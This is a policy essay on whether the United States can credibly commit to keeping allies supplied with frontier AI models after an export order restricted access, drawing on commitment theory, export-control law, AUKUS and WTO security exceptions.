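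Chavez's list of grounds for cutting off an ally deals with misconduct and security failures by partners. In this case, no ally had diverted the models or stolen their weights, and the fault lay in an American product. On a strict reading, the United States would have had no ground for cutting off any particular ally. But Chavez plainly expects it to be able to restrict a dangerous model, because he includes a rule for doing so. His list needs another entry for a serious flaw in the model itself.

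**Notice and repair.** In an ordinary case, the government would have had to tell allies about the problem and its legal basis, and keep the models available during the repair. Allies could not have fixed the flaw themselves, so Anthropic would have had to be given the chance. Anthropic took about two weeks to train a new filter, so on that schedule it might have been ready before any cutoff began.

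Chavez's rules include an emergency track, and the government would almost certainly have called this case an emergency. Officials feared attacks on American networks, and the rules contain no definition of an emergency that would clearly have stopped them from acting the same evening. Anthropic disputed the danger, but the rules name nobody who could have settled the question that night.

Under Rasser's deadlines, reviewers would have had until about 15 June to check the researchers' claim before the government issued an order. If they had found only a narrow flaw, as Anthropic maintained, the response would have been a patch and monitoring. If they had confirmed an acute threat, the government could have issued a temporary order, with a written decision due by mid-July. That last deadline would not have shortened the actual controls, which ended on 30 June.

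A rule requiring milder steps first would have made the government consider something short of withdrawal, even in an emergency. Anthropic might have blocked requests to find software flaws, slowed the service for new accounts or sent risky coding questions to an older model. A hasty filter would have blocked a lot of harmless work and might have missed some attacks. Officials could have rejected it on those grounds, but they would have had to explain their decision, and Lutnick's letter contained no such explanation.

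The narrowest-form rule would probably have changed the order most. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, which was a weak reason to take Mythos 5, a model with fewer safeguards, away from a small group of vetted partners. Under this rule, the government would have needed separate evidence to restrict Mythos 5.

A ban on all foreigners would also have been hard to defend. Nationality is a poor predictor of whether someone will attack a government network, and Anthropic could not check it quickly. The company could more easily have checked which organisation an account belonged to. Lutnick took that approach on 26 June with his list of approved organisations. Under Chavez's rules, he could have started with such a list on 12 June and would have had reason to include allied cyber-defence agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

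Most likely, the government could still have restricted Fable 5 that evening, at least for the uses that worried it, while vetted users in allied countries kept Mythos 5. ENISA, which was still waiting to be connected, would have gained less.

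## What would make such a promise believable?

A government that adopted rules like Chavez's could sincerely promise access in calm times and still have strong reasons to withdraw it in a crisis. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The ally has to decide long before any crisis whether to run its hospitals and tax offices on American AI, and it will judge the promise by what the supplier is likely to want in a severe crisis.

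Doubt about the promise hurts the supplier too. An ally that doubts it will buy less and build more at home, even if the supplier would have kept its word. A supplier that wants the sales, or wants help policing chips, therefore has a reason to look for a way to bind itself.

### Where the power comes from

The United States can cut allies off largely because its companies sold them products that were hard to do without. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) trace how global payment and data networks came to run through a few hubs. SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks, began in the 1970s as a replacement for telegrams and telex. By 2016 it connected some 11,000 financial institutions, and no bank could easily leave on its own.

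A state with legal authority over such a hub can shut others out of it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. The state also needs laws and agencies that can compel the companies running the hub. In 2019 Farrell and Newman thought the United States and its allies had such laws and agencies for payments. They thought the United States could collect the internet data passing through it but could not make American firms cut other countries out. Export control law seems to have filled that gap for frontier models, since one letter from the Commerce Department was enough.

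Their theory also suggests why a supplier might hesitate to cut others off. Countries stay in a network only while it helps them more than it harms them. When Washington moved to exclude the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from global supply chains, Beijing appears to have rethought its reliance on foreign chips. Farrell and Newman think American power would suffer most if allies left, because West European states control some hubs themselves or could build alternatives. A cutoff therefore harms the supplier even if it has made no promise. But allies would take years to leave, and an official who fears an imminent attack may give little weight to that later harm.

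### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how much a country must stand to lose by breaking its promise for allies to believe the promise. Nobody has measured the real values.

Suppose an ally can either rely fully on the supplier's AI or build a weaker substitute at home. Relying is worth 100 to the ally if the supply lasts. A cutoff costs it 150, because it has reorganised its services around a system that no longer works. The substitute is worth 40 whatever happens. If *p* is the chance of a cutoff, the ally relies on the supplier only if

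100(1 − *p*) − 150*p* > 40, which means *p* < 0.24.

An ally that sees a one-in-four chance of a cutoff will build its own system, even though a lasting foreign supply would be worth two and a half times as much.

Now take the supplier's side. A crisis comes with a chance of 0.4. In a crisis the supplier gains something by cutting the ally off, and any gain from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Breaking its promise costs the supplier *c*, which could include lost sales, legal penalties and damaged trust. It cuts the ally off whenever the gain is larger than *c*, so

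*p* = 0.4(1 − *c*/100).

If the supplier would lose nothing by breaking the promise, *p* is 0.4 and the ally builds its own system. The supplier's loss from a breach, *c*, must exceed 40 to bring *p* below 0.24. With these numbers, the value to the ally of relying on the supplier happens to equal *c*, so relying is worth 60 when *c* is 60.

An "ironclad" assurance is worth no more to an ally than a vague one unless the stronger wording makes breaking the promise more damaging to the country that made it.

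An ally that put the chance of a crisis below 0.24 would rely on the supplier even without a promise. That may be why many governments bought American cloud services for years without asking for one. The June order gave them a reason to raise their estimate of the chance of a crisis.

### Raising the cost of a breach

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their intentions believable. They can tie their hands, for example by making a public commitment that voters would punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. In his model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands.

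In the example, tying hands means raising *c*. Sinking costs does not change *c*, because the money is gone whether or not the supplier later breaks the promise. The spending can still reassure an ally that does not know how tempted the supplier would be to cut it off. If Washington paid for a large office to handle allied licences, the ally might reason that only a government planning a long relationship would do so.

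Fearon's argument relies on voters, who are a weak safeguard here because Americans might well approve of a president who kept a dangerous model away from foreigners. Most of the penalty for breaking a promise would therefore have to come from elsewhere, such as lost exports, the courts or the allies themselves. Chavez thinks repetition helps. American officials have publicly promised the UAE continued supply more than once, and he argues that going back on this without a compelling reason would have consequences. By that standard, the assurance India reported would be easy to break, because no American official has confirmed it in public.

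Martin (2010) writes in *International Institutions* that international bodies can create commitments or act as costly signals. The Pax Silica declarations do little of either, since they require almost no sacrifice to sign and set no penalty for violations.

Some evidence suggests that politicians respond to such signals. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found in a survey experiment that both methods affected how members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, judged a country's resolve. But resolve usually means a willingness to stand firm, and an ally dependent on American AI needs to know whether Washington will refrain from cutting it off.

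Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, doubts that states tie their hands much when they commit to going to war. They fear that a binding promise will drag them into the wrong war, so they keep a way out. He finds that every alliance since 1945 has flexible wording that lets a member stay out of a war without violating the treaty. He expects governments to bind themselves more readily with other kinds of promises, where inflexibility is less dangerous.

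Keeping a foreign hospital's software running for another month is much less dangerous than joining a nuclear war. Officials responsible for American networks, at least, may see leaving a powerful hacking tool available to everyone as closer to that level of danger. If Reiter is right, the United States is more likely to make binding promises about established civilian services than about its newest models.

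### Hostages

The supplier can also raise *c* by handing over something valuable that it would lose if it broke its word. The economist Oliver Williamson called this a hostage. His *Credible Commitments* (1983) describes business partners who make irreversible investments that are worth much less outside the relationship. To protect themselves, each side gives the other some security.

Williamson (1985) adds in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* that companies mostly govern such relationships through their own arrangements, and that economists exaggerate how well courts resolve disputes. This applies even more to governments, which often have no court above them that could order a supplier to switch a model back on.

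An ally should ask for security before it becomes dependent. Engel and Helland, in *Does the Fundamental Transformation Deter Trade?*, describe Williamson's observation that competition protects buyers and sellers before they make a deal, but afterwards each is stuck with the other. An ally choosing a cloud provider for its health records can still threaten to go elsewhere. Once it has moved the records and retrained its staff, that threat is much weaker.

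Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, retells a story by the economist Thomas Schelling about a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to free his prisoner, but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but the kidnapper has no reason to believe him. Schelling's solution is for the prisoner to confess a crime of his own to the kidnapper, who then has something to hold against him.

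In Raub's simplest model, the gain from cheating is fixed and known, and a hostage works if it is worth more than that gain to the person who gives it. In the example, the gain varies from crisis to crisis, so a hostage worth 60 to the supplier protects the ally only when the supplier would gain less than 60 by cheating.

A hostage can also compensate the ally for a cutoff. If the supplier's forfeited 60 went to the ally, the ally would lose 90 in a cutoff instead of 150, and the value of relying on the supplier would rise from 60 to about 70. A fine paid to the US Treasury would deter American officials just as much, but the ally would still lose the full 150.

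Raub assumes that anyone who cheats automatically loses the hostage, but governments cannot count on this. An ally could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, for instance, but doing so would also hurt its own companies. If the supplier expects the ally to back down, the hostage adds little to *c*.

### Why "never" is less believable than a promise with limits

The simplest promise would be never to cut an ally off. In the example, the ally could fully believe it only if *c* were at least 100, the supplier's largest possible gain from breaking it. If *c* is 60, the supplier will cut the ally off in the worst 40% of crises despite the promise.

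The alternative is a promise with an escape clause. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) defines an escape clause as a provision that lets a country suspend its concessions without violating the agreement. Suppose the clause allows a cutoff when the supplier's gain is above 90. The supplier faces no penalty for using the clause but must provide continuity protection, which lowers the ally's loss from 150 to 50.

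With *c* still at 60, there are three possible outcomes:

- The supplier breaks its promise because its gain is between 60 and 90. The chance of this is 0.12, and the ally loses 150.
- The supplier uses the clause because its gain is above 90. The chance is 0.04, and the ally loses 50.
- The supply continues. The chance is 0.84, and the ally gets 100.

The ally's average value is 84 − 18 − 2 = 64, compared with 60 before.

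All of this improvement comes from continuity protection. Letting the supplier cut the ally off in those extreme crises leaves the ally no worse off, because the supplier would have done so anyway. The supplier also gains, because it no longer loses 60 when it acts in a real emergency, though keeping essential services running would offset some of that gain.

Clear limits might also make suppliers lose more from the remaining breaches. If a supplier promises "never" and then cuts off an ally in an obvious emergency, many governments will excuse it, and it can ask them to excuse the next cutoff too. Written exceptions make any cutoff outside them plainly a breach. If this raised *c* from 60 to 80, the value of relying would reach 84. A promise of "never" that the ally fully believed would raise that value to 100, but it would require a loss from breach that no supplier has shown any sign of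 accepting.

### What should it cost to use the escape clause?

Rosendorff and Milner's model suggests that an escape clause should carry a penalty. In the model, two governments agree to keep trade barriers low, knowing that either may later face strong pressure at home to protect an industry. The clause lets a government raise its barriers temporarily, accept a penalty and then return to the agreement. Governments use the clause constantly if the penalty is too low, and they abandon the agreement under severe pressure if it is too high.

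The same thing happens in the example if the supplier may use the clause in any crisis without proving that its gain is above 90. These values hold if *c* is 60 and continuity protection applies whenever the supplier uses the clause.

| Type of promise | Value of relying, to the ally |
|---|---|
| No escape clause | 60 |
| Clause only for gains above 90, free to use | 64 |
| Clause for any crisis, free to use | 40 |
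| Clause for any crisis, at a cost of 40 | 64 |
| Clause for any crisis, at a cost just under 60 | 76 |
| Clause for any crisis, at a cost above 60 | 60 |

If the supplier can use the clause whenever it likes without paying, the ally is no better off than with its home-built substitute. Raising the price of using the clause helps until the price passes 60. Above that, it is cheaper for the supplier to break the promise outright, and the ally loses its continuity protection.

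Trade law offers some support for the idea that governments use an exception less often when using it has greater drawbacks for them. American companies that want protection under the main US escape clause must first convince a federal commission that imports have seriously injured their industry, or threaten to. Between 1975 and 1990 they brought 92 cases, and 13 industries won protection. Acting on complaints about "dumping", or unfairly cheap imports, usually has fewer drawbacks for a government, and governments worldwide have used that route more than 2,000 times since 1970. The two counts cover different countries and periods, so the comparison is rough.

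Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach, because governments are less afraid of committing to permanent terms. An escape clause might appeal to officials in Washington who would refuse a promise without exceptions.

But the theory fits AI imperfectly. It describes two identical countries, each of which tolerates the other's use of the clause because it may need the same favour later. Most allies have no frontier models to withhold from the United States, so a penalty or a hostage would have to discourage it from using the clause.

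### Five requirements

To be believable, the promise must state the grounds for a cutoff, and the ally must be able to see when it is broken. Breaking it must carry a real penalty, and a neutral party must establish the facts. The ally must also be able to show that it is meeting its own obligations.

Nobody outside a government can observe whether its gain from a cutoff is 85 or 95, so the promise has to name events that others can recognise, such as the theft of model weights or the diversion of chips. A loosely worded promise is easy to keep, but the ally learns little from it. Reiter finds no clear violation of an alliance treaty since 1945, after allowing for the treaties' flexible language. An ally could take that record as evidence that governments keep their promises, or that they word them loosely enough to avoid breaking them.

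The supplier loses nothing from a breach that stays hidden. Suppose the supplier weakens a model gradually, or quietly asks the developer to delay updates, and the ally notices only half the time. A loss of 60 then deters no better than a certain loss of 30, which is below the 40 the ally needs. The promise should cover such partial measures, and somebody would have to test the service regularly to detect them.

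The size of the penalty matters more than its form. A law, a treaty or a contract could each discourage a breach, but only if the people deciding on the cutoff expect to bear the penalty.

The neutral finding of fact is probably the hardest requirement for the United States to accept, because the evidence may be secret. Trade negotiators face a similar problem. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, consider agreements in which each government alone knows how much political pressure it is under, and no outsider can enforce the terms. A supplier in that position can always claim an emergency. If it also judges the claim, it can invoke the clause for extreme cases freely in any crisis, and the value of relying on the promise falls from 64 to 40.

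The fact-finder would not need the power to restore access. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, the international institution only checks whether a country using the escape clause has paid the penalty and tells the others. Even if Washington would never let foreigners overrule an export order, it might accept a small, security-cleared panel that could say publicly whether the stated ground for an order existed.

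The ally's conduct affects how often crises happen. If audits and chip tracking lowered the chance of a crisis from 0.4 to 0.3, the supplier's loss from breaking its promise would have to exceed only 20 instead of 40. The checks would also make it harder for the supplier to use an unproven suspicion of diversion as an excuse for breaking the promise. An ally may want these inspections even if it finds them intrusive, provided the results count in its favour.

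### What the example leaves out

The example counts only cutoffs that happen, but a supplier can also profit from threatening one. An ally that relies on foreign AI would go from a benefit of 100 to a loss of 150 if it were cut off, so it might concede a great deal in a tariff dispute to avoid that. The more the supplier would lose by breaking its promise, the less believable such threats are. The promise is therefore worth more to the ally than the example shows, and the supplier gives up more by making it.

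The value of *c* is also fixed in the example, but a new president or a shift in power could change it. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, worries that the United States might promise access while it needs allied chips, then change its mind once superintelligence had made it dominant. An ally deciding whether to depend on American AI for twenty years has to guess how much breaking the promise would hurt the United States in year fifteen.

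Forethought suggests that allies adopt more American AI, so that its developers would lose more by cutting them off. But a cutoff would then hurt the allies more too. If an ally's loss rose from 150 to 250, *c* would have to exceed about 57 for relying to make sense. The developers' lost revenue would also have to matter to the government that gives the order, and in June it did not matter enough to prevent an order.

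In practice, an ally can rely on American AI for some services and not others. A country could run its emergency services on a weaker domestic system and use American models for everything else. This would reduce both its benefit from those models and the damage from a cutoff, so it might accept a weaker promise.

Finally, the example treats the supplier as a single decision-maker. The Commerce Department could issue the June order without consulting the diplomats who would have to face angry allies. A breach could lose the United States a great deal of trust and exports, with almost no consequences for the office that ordered it.

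## Can the United States bind itself in law?

Congress can pass a law that restricts when U.S. officials may cut off an ally, and the President would have to obey it, but no law can stop a later Congress from repealing it. Several other legal instruments are more binding than a spoken assurance but less binding than a statute, and they differ mainly in who can undo them and how quickly.

| Instrument | Who can make it | Who can undo it | How fast |
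|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Any senior official | That official or a successor; other departments may ignore it | At once |
| Export licence | BIS | BIS | At once |
| Regulation or licence exception | BIS | BIS, after telling two committees of Congress | Within days if it skips public comment |
| Executive order | The President | Any President | At once |
| Executive agreement | The President, sometimes with authority from Congress | Any President | After any notice period in the agreement |
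| Government contract | An agency with the legal authority and the money | An agency can break it and a new law can override it, though the government may owe damages | At once, but a claim for damages can take years |
| Statute | Congress and the President | Congress and the President | Usually months or years |
| Treaty | The President and two-thirds of the Senate | In practice, the President | After the treaty's notice period, often six months or a year |

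Chavez describes the present position as "permanent power, temporary restraint", because the powers to cut off an ally rest on statutes while the promises not to use them rest on instruments near the top of the table. He gives the example of President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which required leading developers to report their safety test results to officials. Donald Trump cancelled it on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

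### Licences and regulations

A company has more protection when it applies for an export licence than after it gets one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* rules require the bureau to warn an applicant in writing if it intends to refuse a licence. The bureau must give the legal basis and, as far as national security and foreign policy allow, its reasons. The applicant has 20 days to respond and can appeal a final refusal.

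A licence usually lasts four years, but BIS can revoke it at any time without notice. If the goods are already at sea, BIS can order the ship to unload them or bring them back. The eCFR's *Protective administrative measures* also lets BIS revoke licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to export without applying for a licence.

The export rules used to limit when BIS could revoke a license. Until 2011, they provided for revocation when BIS knew that someone had broken the rules or was about to. BIS deleted those words in the *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (Federal Register, 2011) so that it could stop a licensed export in which the United States later had an interest, "including a foreign policy interest", even if the exporter had done nothing wrong. It called the change a clarification, took no public comments and put it into effect immediately. BIS could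 delete a new regulation protecting allies in the same way.

A limit on revoking licences would not have helped foreign users of Fable 5 in June 2026. There were no licences to revoke, because nobody had needed one until Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter imposed the requirement. To protect users of hosted models, a promise has to restrict new licence requirements as well as revocations.

### Why courts rarely review export controls

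Most federal agencies have to consult the public before issuing a rule, and a court can strike down a decision that is arbitrary or poorly reasoned. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), a section of the Export Control Reform Act, exempts most decisions made under the act from these ordinary provisions on rulemaking and judicial review.

The exemption is older than the 2018 act. But Congress stated in the earlier export statute (*Administrative procedure and judicial review*, U.S. Code) that it intended the public to have a chance to comment on new controls where practicable. The corresponding section of the 2018 act has no such statement and only requires the President to notify one committee in each house before amending the export regulations. This duty probably does not apply to a letter to a single company, because such a letter does not amend the regulations.

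There are good reasons for some of these limits on advance notice and judicial review. If BIS had to announce new chip controls months ahead, Chinese buyers would stock up before they took effect. Judges are also poorly placed to assess secret intelligence about a foreign buyer. But these arguments are weaker when the government withdraws an AI service from a hospital in an allied country, since advance notice would not lead the hospital to stockpile a model's answers.

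Companies can still argue in court that the government violated the Constitution, for example by restricting speech, or that officials claimed a power the statute does not give them. The dispute over whether using a hosted model counts as an export is about statutory power. But companies generally cannot ask a judge to decide whether an order was sensible or well supported by evidence, which was Anthropic's main complaint in June.

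### What a President can promise alone

An executive order can bind officials while it lasts. For example, a President could order that no cutoff of an ally take effect until the State Department had reviewed it. The State, Defense and Energy departments can already review any licence application, and a department that disagrees with the result can take the dispute as far as the President. The section on revoking licences provides for no such review. An order that added one would require the United States to give up little and would give diplomats a say, but the next President could cancel it.

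A President can also sign an executive agreement with another government without Senate approval. The agreement can require notice before either side leaves, which would give an ally time to move its services elsewhere. But such an agreement cannot repeal a statute, so the Commerce Department would keep its statutory powers unless Congress authorised a change to them.

Congress sometimes gives that authority in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026), the President may exempt a country from arms-export licensing after signing a binding agreement that requires the country to adopt controls at least comparable to American ones. Two congressional committees must get 30 days' notice. Congress could authorise similar agreements on AI, so that the President would not need a new law for each ally.

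### Could a contract pay for a broken promise?

An ally might prefer a contract with the US government that it can enforce in court. But American courts hesitate to let the government's contracts restrict its power to make laws.

In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a man had bought surplus silk from an army salvage board, which agreed to ship it promptly. Another government agency, the Railroad Administration, had placed an embargo on silk freight, so the silk stayed in Washington while prices fell. Horowitz had to sell it for $10,811.84 less than he expected, and he sued. The Supreme Court ruled that the government, when sued over a contract, was not liable for its "public and general acts as a sovereign." Lawyers call this the sovereign acts doctrine.

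An ally's case could be similar. One part of the Commerce Department might promise chips for a foreign data centre, and another might then ban their export. If the ban applied to everyone, the government would have a strong defence. A letter like Lutnick's, which named one company and two models, would be harder to call public and general.

Under a second doctrine, called unmistakability, the government gives up sovereign power in a contract only if the contract says so in unmistakable terms. A press statement calling a commitment "ironclad" would fall far short of that standard.

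These doctrines still leave some room for damages. In the 1980s, many American savings banks were failing and owed more than they owned. Regulators persuaded healthier banks and outside investors to take them over. To make the takeovers possible, regulators let the buyers count part of the shortfall as an asset, called supervisory goodwill, towards the capital they had to hold. Congress banned this in 1989, and regulators seized two of the three banks that later brought the case.

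In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), seven of the nine Supreme Court justices found the government liable. The 1989 law remained in force, but the government had to pay for breaking its promise. Four of the seven read the contracts as insurance, under which the government kept its power to change the rules but agreed to bear the cost if it did. The other three thought the government had promised, in unmistakable terms, to regulate the banks in a particular way.

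A contract on AI could use the same approach. The US government could still change its export laws, but would have to pay the customer's losses if a change interrupted a protected service. The agency signing the contract would need clear authority from Congress, because federal law generally forbids agencies to take on open-ended debts that Congress has not funded.

Damages would discourage a cutoff and help the customer pay for a replacement. But *Winstar* reached the Supreme Court seven years after the law that broke the promise, and a hospital that lost access would need a replacement within a week. A contract should therefore fix the sum in advance or require a quick first payment.

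### What a statute cannot do

A statute is the strongest promise the United States can make under its own law. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and the President's power to control exports comes largely from Congress, so Congress can attach conditions to that power.

Congress cannot make the conditions permanent. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1810 that "one legislature cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature", and that rule still holds. A later Congress could repeal the promise or pass a law that contradicts it. But repeal normally needs both houses and the President's signature, and most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster. An ally would usually have advance warning of a repeal, unlike with Lutnick's letter.

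Emergency powers are a more immediate problem. When the main export-control statute lapsed in August 2001, President Bush declared an emergency and kept all the export regulations in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. His successors renewed the arrangement until Congress passed a new statute in 2018. If Congress limited only the powers in the 2018 act, a President could still try to cut off an ally under the emergency act, so Congress would have to write the limit into both laws.

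Congress also cannot keep a veto over cutoffs. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress may not cancel an executive decision by a vote of one house. It has to pass a law, which the President can veto. Congress could instead provide that a cutoff expires after, say, 30 days unless a new law extends it, so the President would need votes in Congress to continue it.

### Why a treaty might be weaker than a statute

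Treaties are easier to leave than statutes, although they are harder to make because two-thirds of the Senate must consent. In December 1978 President Carter announced he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan, using a clause that let either side withdraw on a year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that he needed their approval.

In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case without deciding who was right. Four justices thought it was a political question that courts should not answer. A fifth, Lewis Powell, thought the case came too early because Congress as a whole had not challenged the President. The treaty ended, and later Presidents have left other treaties on their own authority, including, in 2002, the one limiting missile defences.

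Congress has tried to close this gap for NATO. A December 2023 law forbids the President to withdraw from the alliance without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. No court has tested it. Congress could pass a similar law for a treaty on AI access, but much of the protection would then come from the law rather than the treaty.

Treaties can also take years to come into force and lose coverage over time. In 2007, the United States signed treaties with Britain and Australia to exempt some arms trade with them from licensing. According to *Senate Report 111-302*, Congress had to pass another law before the government could punish violations in the usual way. The treaties took effect only in 2012 and 2013. They excluded some types of equipment from the start, and their coverage shrank when the Obama administration moved many items from the State Department's arms controls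 to the Commerce Department's list. A promise about AI should therefore name the technology it protects, whichever department controls it.

A treaty would not automatically give an ally a claim for money, either. The federal court that hears contract claims against the government cannot hear claims that depend on a treaty unless Congress authorizes it to.

### The security exception in trade law

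The United States has already accepted limits on export restrictions as a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) prohibits most bans and licensing restrictions on exports of goods, such as chips. But Article XXI lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including those involving military supplies or a "war or other emergency in international relations". A similar exception in the agreement on services would probably apply to hosted models.

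For decades governments disagreed about whether anyone could review a claim under Article XXI. A WTO panel gave the first ruling in 2019, after Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods from crossing Russian territory to Central Asia. Russia said only it could judge the matter, and the United States also argued that the panel could not review such a claim.

The panel disagreed and held that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed. A government may largely choose which security interests to protect, but it must describe them in good faith, and its measures must have some plausible connection to them. Russia still won, because its conflict with Ukraine since 2014 was plainly an emergency in international relations.

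This reasoning would help an ally more than it helped Ukraine, because the United States would struggle to show an emergency in its relations with Japan or Britain. In 2022, other WTO panels rejected its use of the exception to defend tariffs on steel and aluminium, many of which fell on allies. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal because the United States has blocked new appointments.

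The timetable is another obstacle. A government must normally allow 60 days for talks before it can ask for a panel, and the June order lasted 18 days. WTO remedies also apply to future conduct, so a country that has already ended a cutoff generally owes nothing for the harm it caused.

Allies could ask for a narrower security exception in a new agreement, but the United States has been moving toward broader ones. Its 2020 trade agreement with Canada and Mexico lets each country do whatever it considers necessary for its essential security, without limiting this to listed circumstances such as a war or an emergency.

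### The AUKUS exemption

Congress has written access for allies into law once in a closely related field, arms exports. AUKUS is a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, announced in 2021. One part will provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and the other develops advanced military technology. American arms-export licensing was slowing the technology work, so in December 2023 Congress created a licensing exemption.

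The U.S. Code requires the President to decide whether each of the two countries has export controls comparable to American ones and a similar exemption for American exports. If so, he "shall immediately exempt" it from arms-export licensing. If not, he must list what the country still needs to do and reassess it at least every 120 days. This is much firmer than the promises to "endeavor" in the Pax Silica declaration, and it lets an ally that falls short qualify later. Both countries changed their own laws, and the State Department told Congress in August 2024 that they qualified. The exemption took effect that September under an interim rule from the State Department (2024).

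The President may suspend the exemption on only two grounds. The first is that the ally no longer has comparable controls and a substantial change in circumstances has made suspension necessary to protect vital American interests. The second is that the ally has dropped its own exemption for American exports. In either case, he must send two congressional committees a detailed written justification that describes what both countries are doing to fix the problem. He must then reassess the ally at least every 120 days and restore the exemption once the ally qualifies again.

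A tariff dispute would not be a valid ground for suspension. But the President needs no outside approval and does not have to wait after writing to Congress, so a suspension could still take effect without warning to the ally. The statute also gives the ally no right to damages and no tribunal to hear a claim.

The exemption covers only approved users, and only transfers within the three countries. By December 2025 more than 700 British and Australian organisations had joined, according to the Federal Register (2025). The State Department also keeps a list of excluded technologies. In a review of three months of licence requests for the two countries, it found that about 18% would still have needed a licence because of the list. It processed those requests in 16.6 days on average.

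Most American arms sales to Australia are outside the exemption because the US government sells directly to the Australian government. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service (2026) in January that the department was not changing the process for these sales.

The exclusions also offer a way around the limits on suspension. Washington could leave the exemption formally in place while adding technologies to the excluded list, or the Secretary of State could withdraw approval from particular users. The statute requires the President to justify a suspension to Congress, but it does not require this for either of these steps. The department has promised to review the list every year for the first five years and publish any changes, which would at least let allies see which technologies had been added.

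The exemption expires in December 2038 unless the Secretary of State renews it for another five years. Congress has so far loosened the exemption's terms. A December 2025 amendment ended the requirement to notify Congress of certain large exports under the exemption, according to notes in the U.S. Code's *Control of arms exports and imports*.

Canada's older exemption, which rests mainly on regulations, has been less steady. In April 1999 the State Department removed several types of equipment from it after finding unauthorised exports. Canada, one of the United States' closest allies, agreed that October to tighten its controls, but the department did not widen the exemption again until 2001.

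Britain and Australia had the AUKUS exemption in June 2026, but both lost access to Fable 5. The exemption applies only to arms-export licensing, and Lutnick acted under a separate Commerce Department law.

### What an AI statute could contain

Congress could use the AUKUS exemption as a model for AI, with stronger limits on suspension. It could name the protected countries in the statute, so that no official could remove one by changing a list. It could also give other countries the same right to be told what they must do to qualify.

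To cut off a protected country, the President would have to sign a written finding that one of the permitted grounds existed. Requiring the President's own signature would make it harder for one department to act without the others. The ally would get the finding before the cutoff or, in an emergency, within a few days after it. Congress would get it too, with the evidence in a classified annex if necessary. The limits would apply to export controls and emergency sanctions, and to private letters as well as published rules. They would also have to cover exclusions of particular products and users, or the government could use such exclusions to get around the limits, as it can under AUKUS.

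Congress could restore some judicial review without asking judges to reassess intelligence. A court could check whether the President had made the required finding, cited a ground listed in the statute and met the deadlines. An order that failed any of these tests would lapse. American companies would be the most obvious plaintiffs, since they receive the orders and lose the sales, but the statute could also let foreign customers sue.

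Congress could set up a fund to compensate operators of essential services that lose access through no fault of their own. It could also protect existing contracts from new export controls, as it did for farm exports in the 1980s.

An independent body to check the facts would be harder to secure. Chavez points to the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned the President's power over personnel, and warns that a statute has to protect the people who judge disputes as well as the rules they apply. Rasser's proposed agency would depend on leaders with fixed terms. If a President can remove them for reaching a conclusion the President dislikes, an ally will not trust their findings much.

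### Who can promise for Europe?

A reciprocal deal with the European Union has a further difficulty, because no single European institution controls everything the United States wants. The EU makes trade policy for all 27 members, so the European Commission can negotiate tariff cuts on their behalf, subject to approval by member governments and the European Parliament.

The EU has a common regulation on exports of technology with both civilian and military uses, but national authorities decide on individual licences. The EU's founding treaty also says that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State." If the United States wanted a promise about exports of ASML's chipmaking machines, it would need one from the Dutch government. Sharing intelligence about a suspicious data-centre customer, or vetting the people who work there, would also depend largely on national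 agencies.

The EU could sign a single agreement covering both trade and security, but each member state would probably have to ratify it too, which can be slow. The Belgian region of Wallonia held up the signing of the EU's trade agreement with Canada in 2016. Most of that agreement took effect provisionally in 2017, while national parliaments continued to debate it for years.

Washington could instead make separate deals with the countries that matter most for AI. It already assesses each country's export controls separately under AUKUS, and the Netherlands might qualify well before some other EU members. But most controlled civilian technology can move between EU countries without an EU export licence, so American officials would worry that chips sent freely to the Netherlands could end up in a member state with weaker enforcement. They could keep re-export limits on the chips, but Dutch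 companies would then have to treat other EU countries as foreign destinations despite the single market.

A two-part arrangement would fit Europe's laws better. The EU would adopt common security standards for data centres and offer trade terms, while each government would sign its own commitments on licensing, vetting and enforcement. Each country could be protected as soon as it signed. The agreement would have to specify what happens when one member breaks its commitments, since otherwise Washington could use a failure in one country to justify cutting off the other 26.

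## Could technology, contracts or bargaining power make the promise hold?

An ally that doubts the US promise can try to make a cutoff slower, less damaging to itself or more harmful to the United States. It can buy cloud services designed to keep running despite a cutoff order, keep computing power and models on its own territory, or use its control over something American AI companies need. It can also try to do without American AI, which is the most expensive choice.

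### What cloud providers can guarantee

In April 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised that the company would "promptly and vigorously contest" in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, Fortune reported. If Microsoft lost, European partners could keep services running with a copy of its code stored in Switzerland. According to Technology Record, Smith said Microsoft would make the commitment legally binding by writing it into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission.

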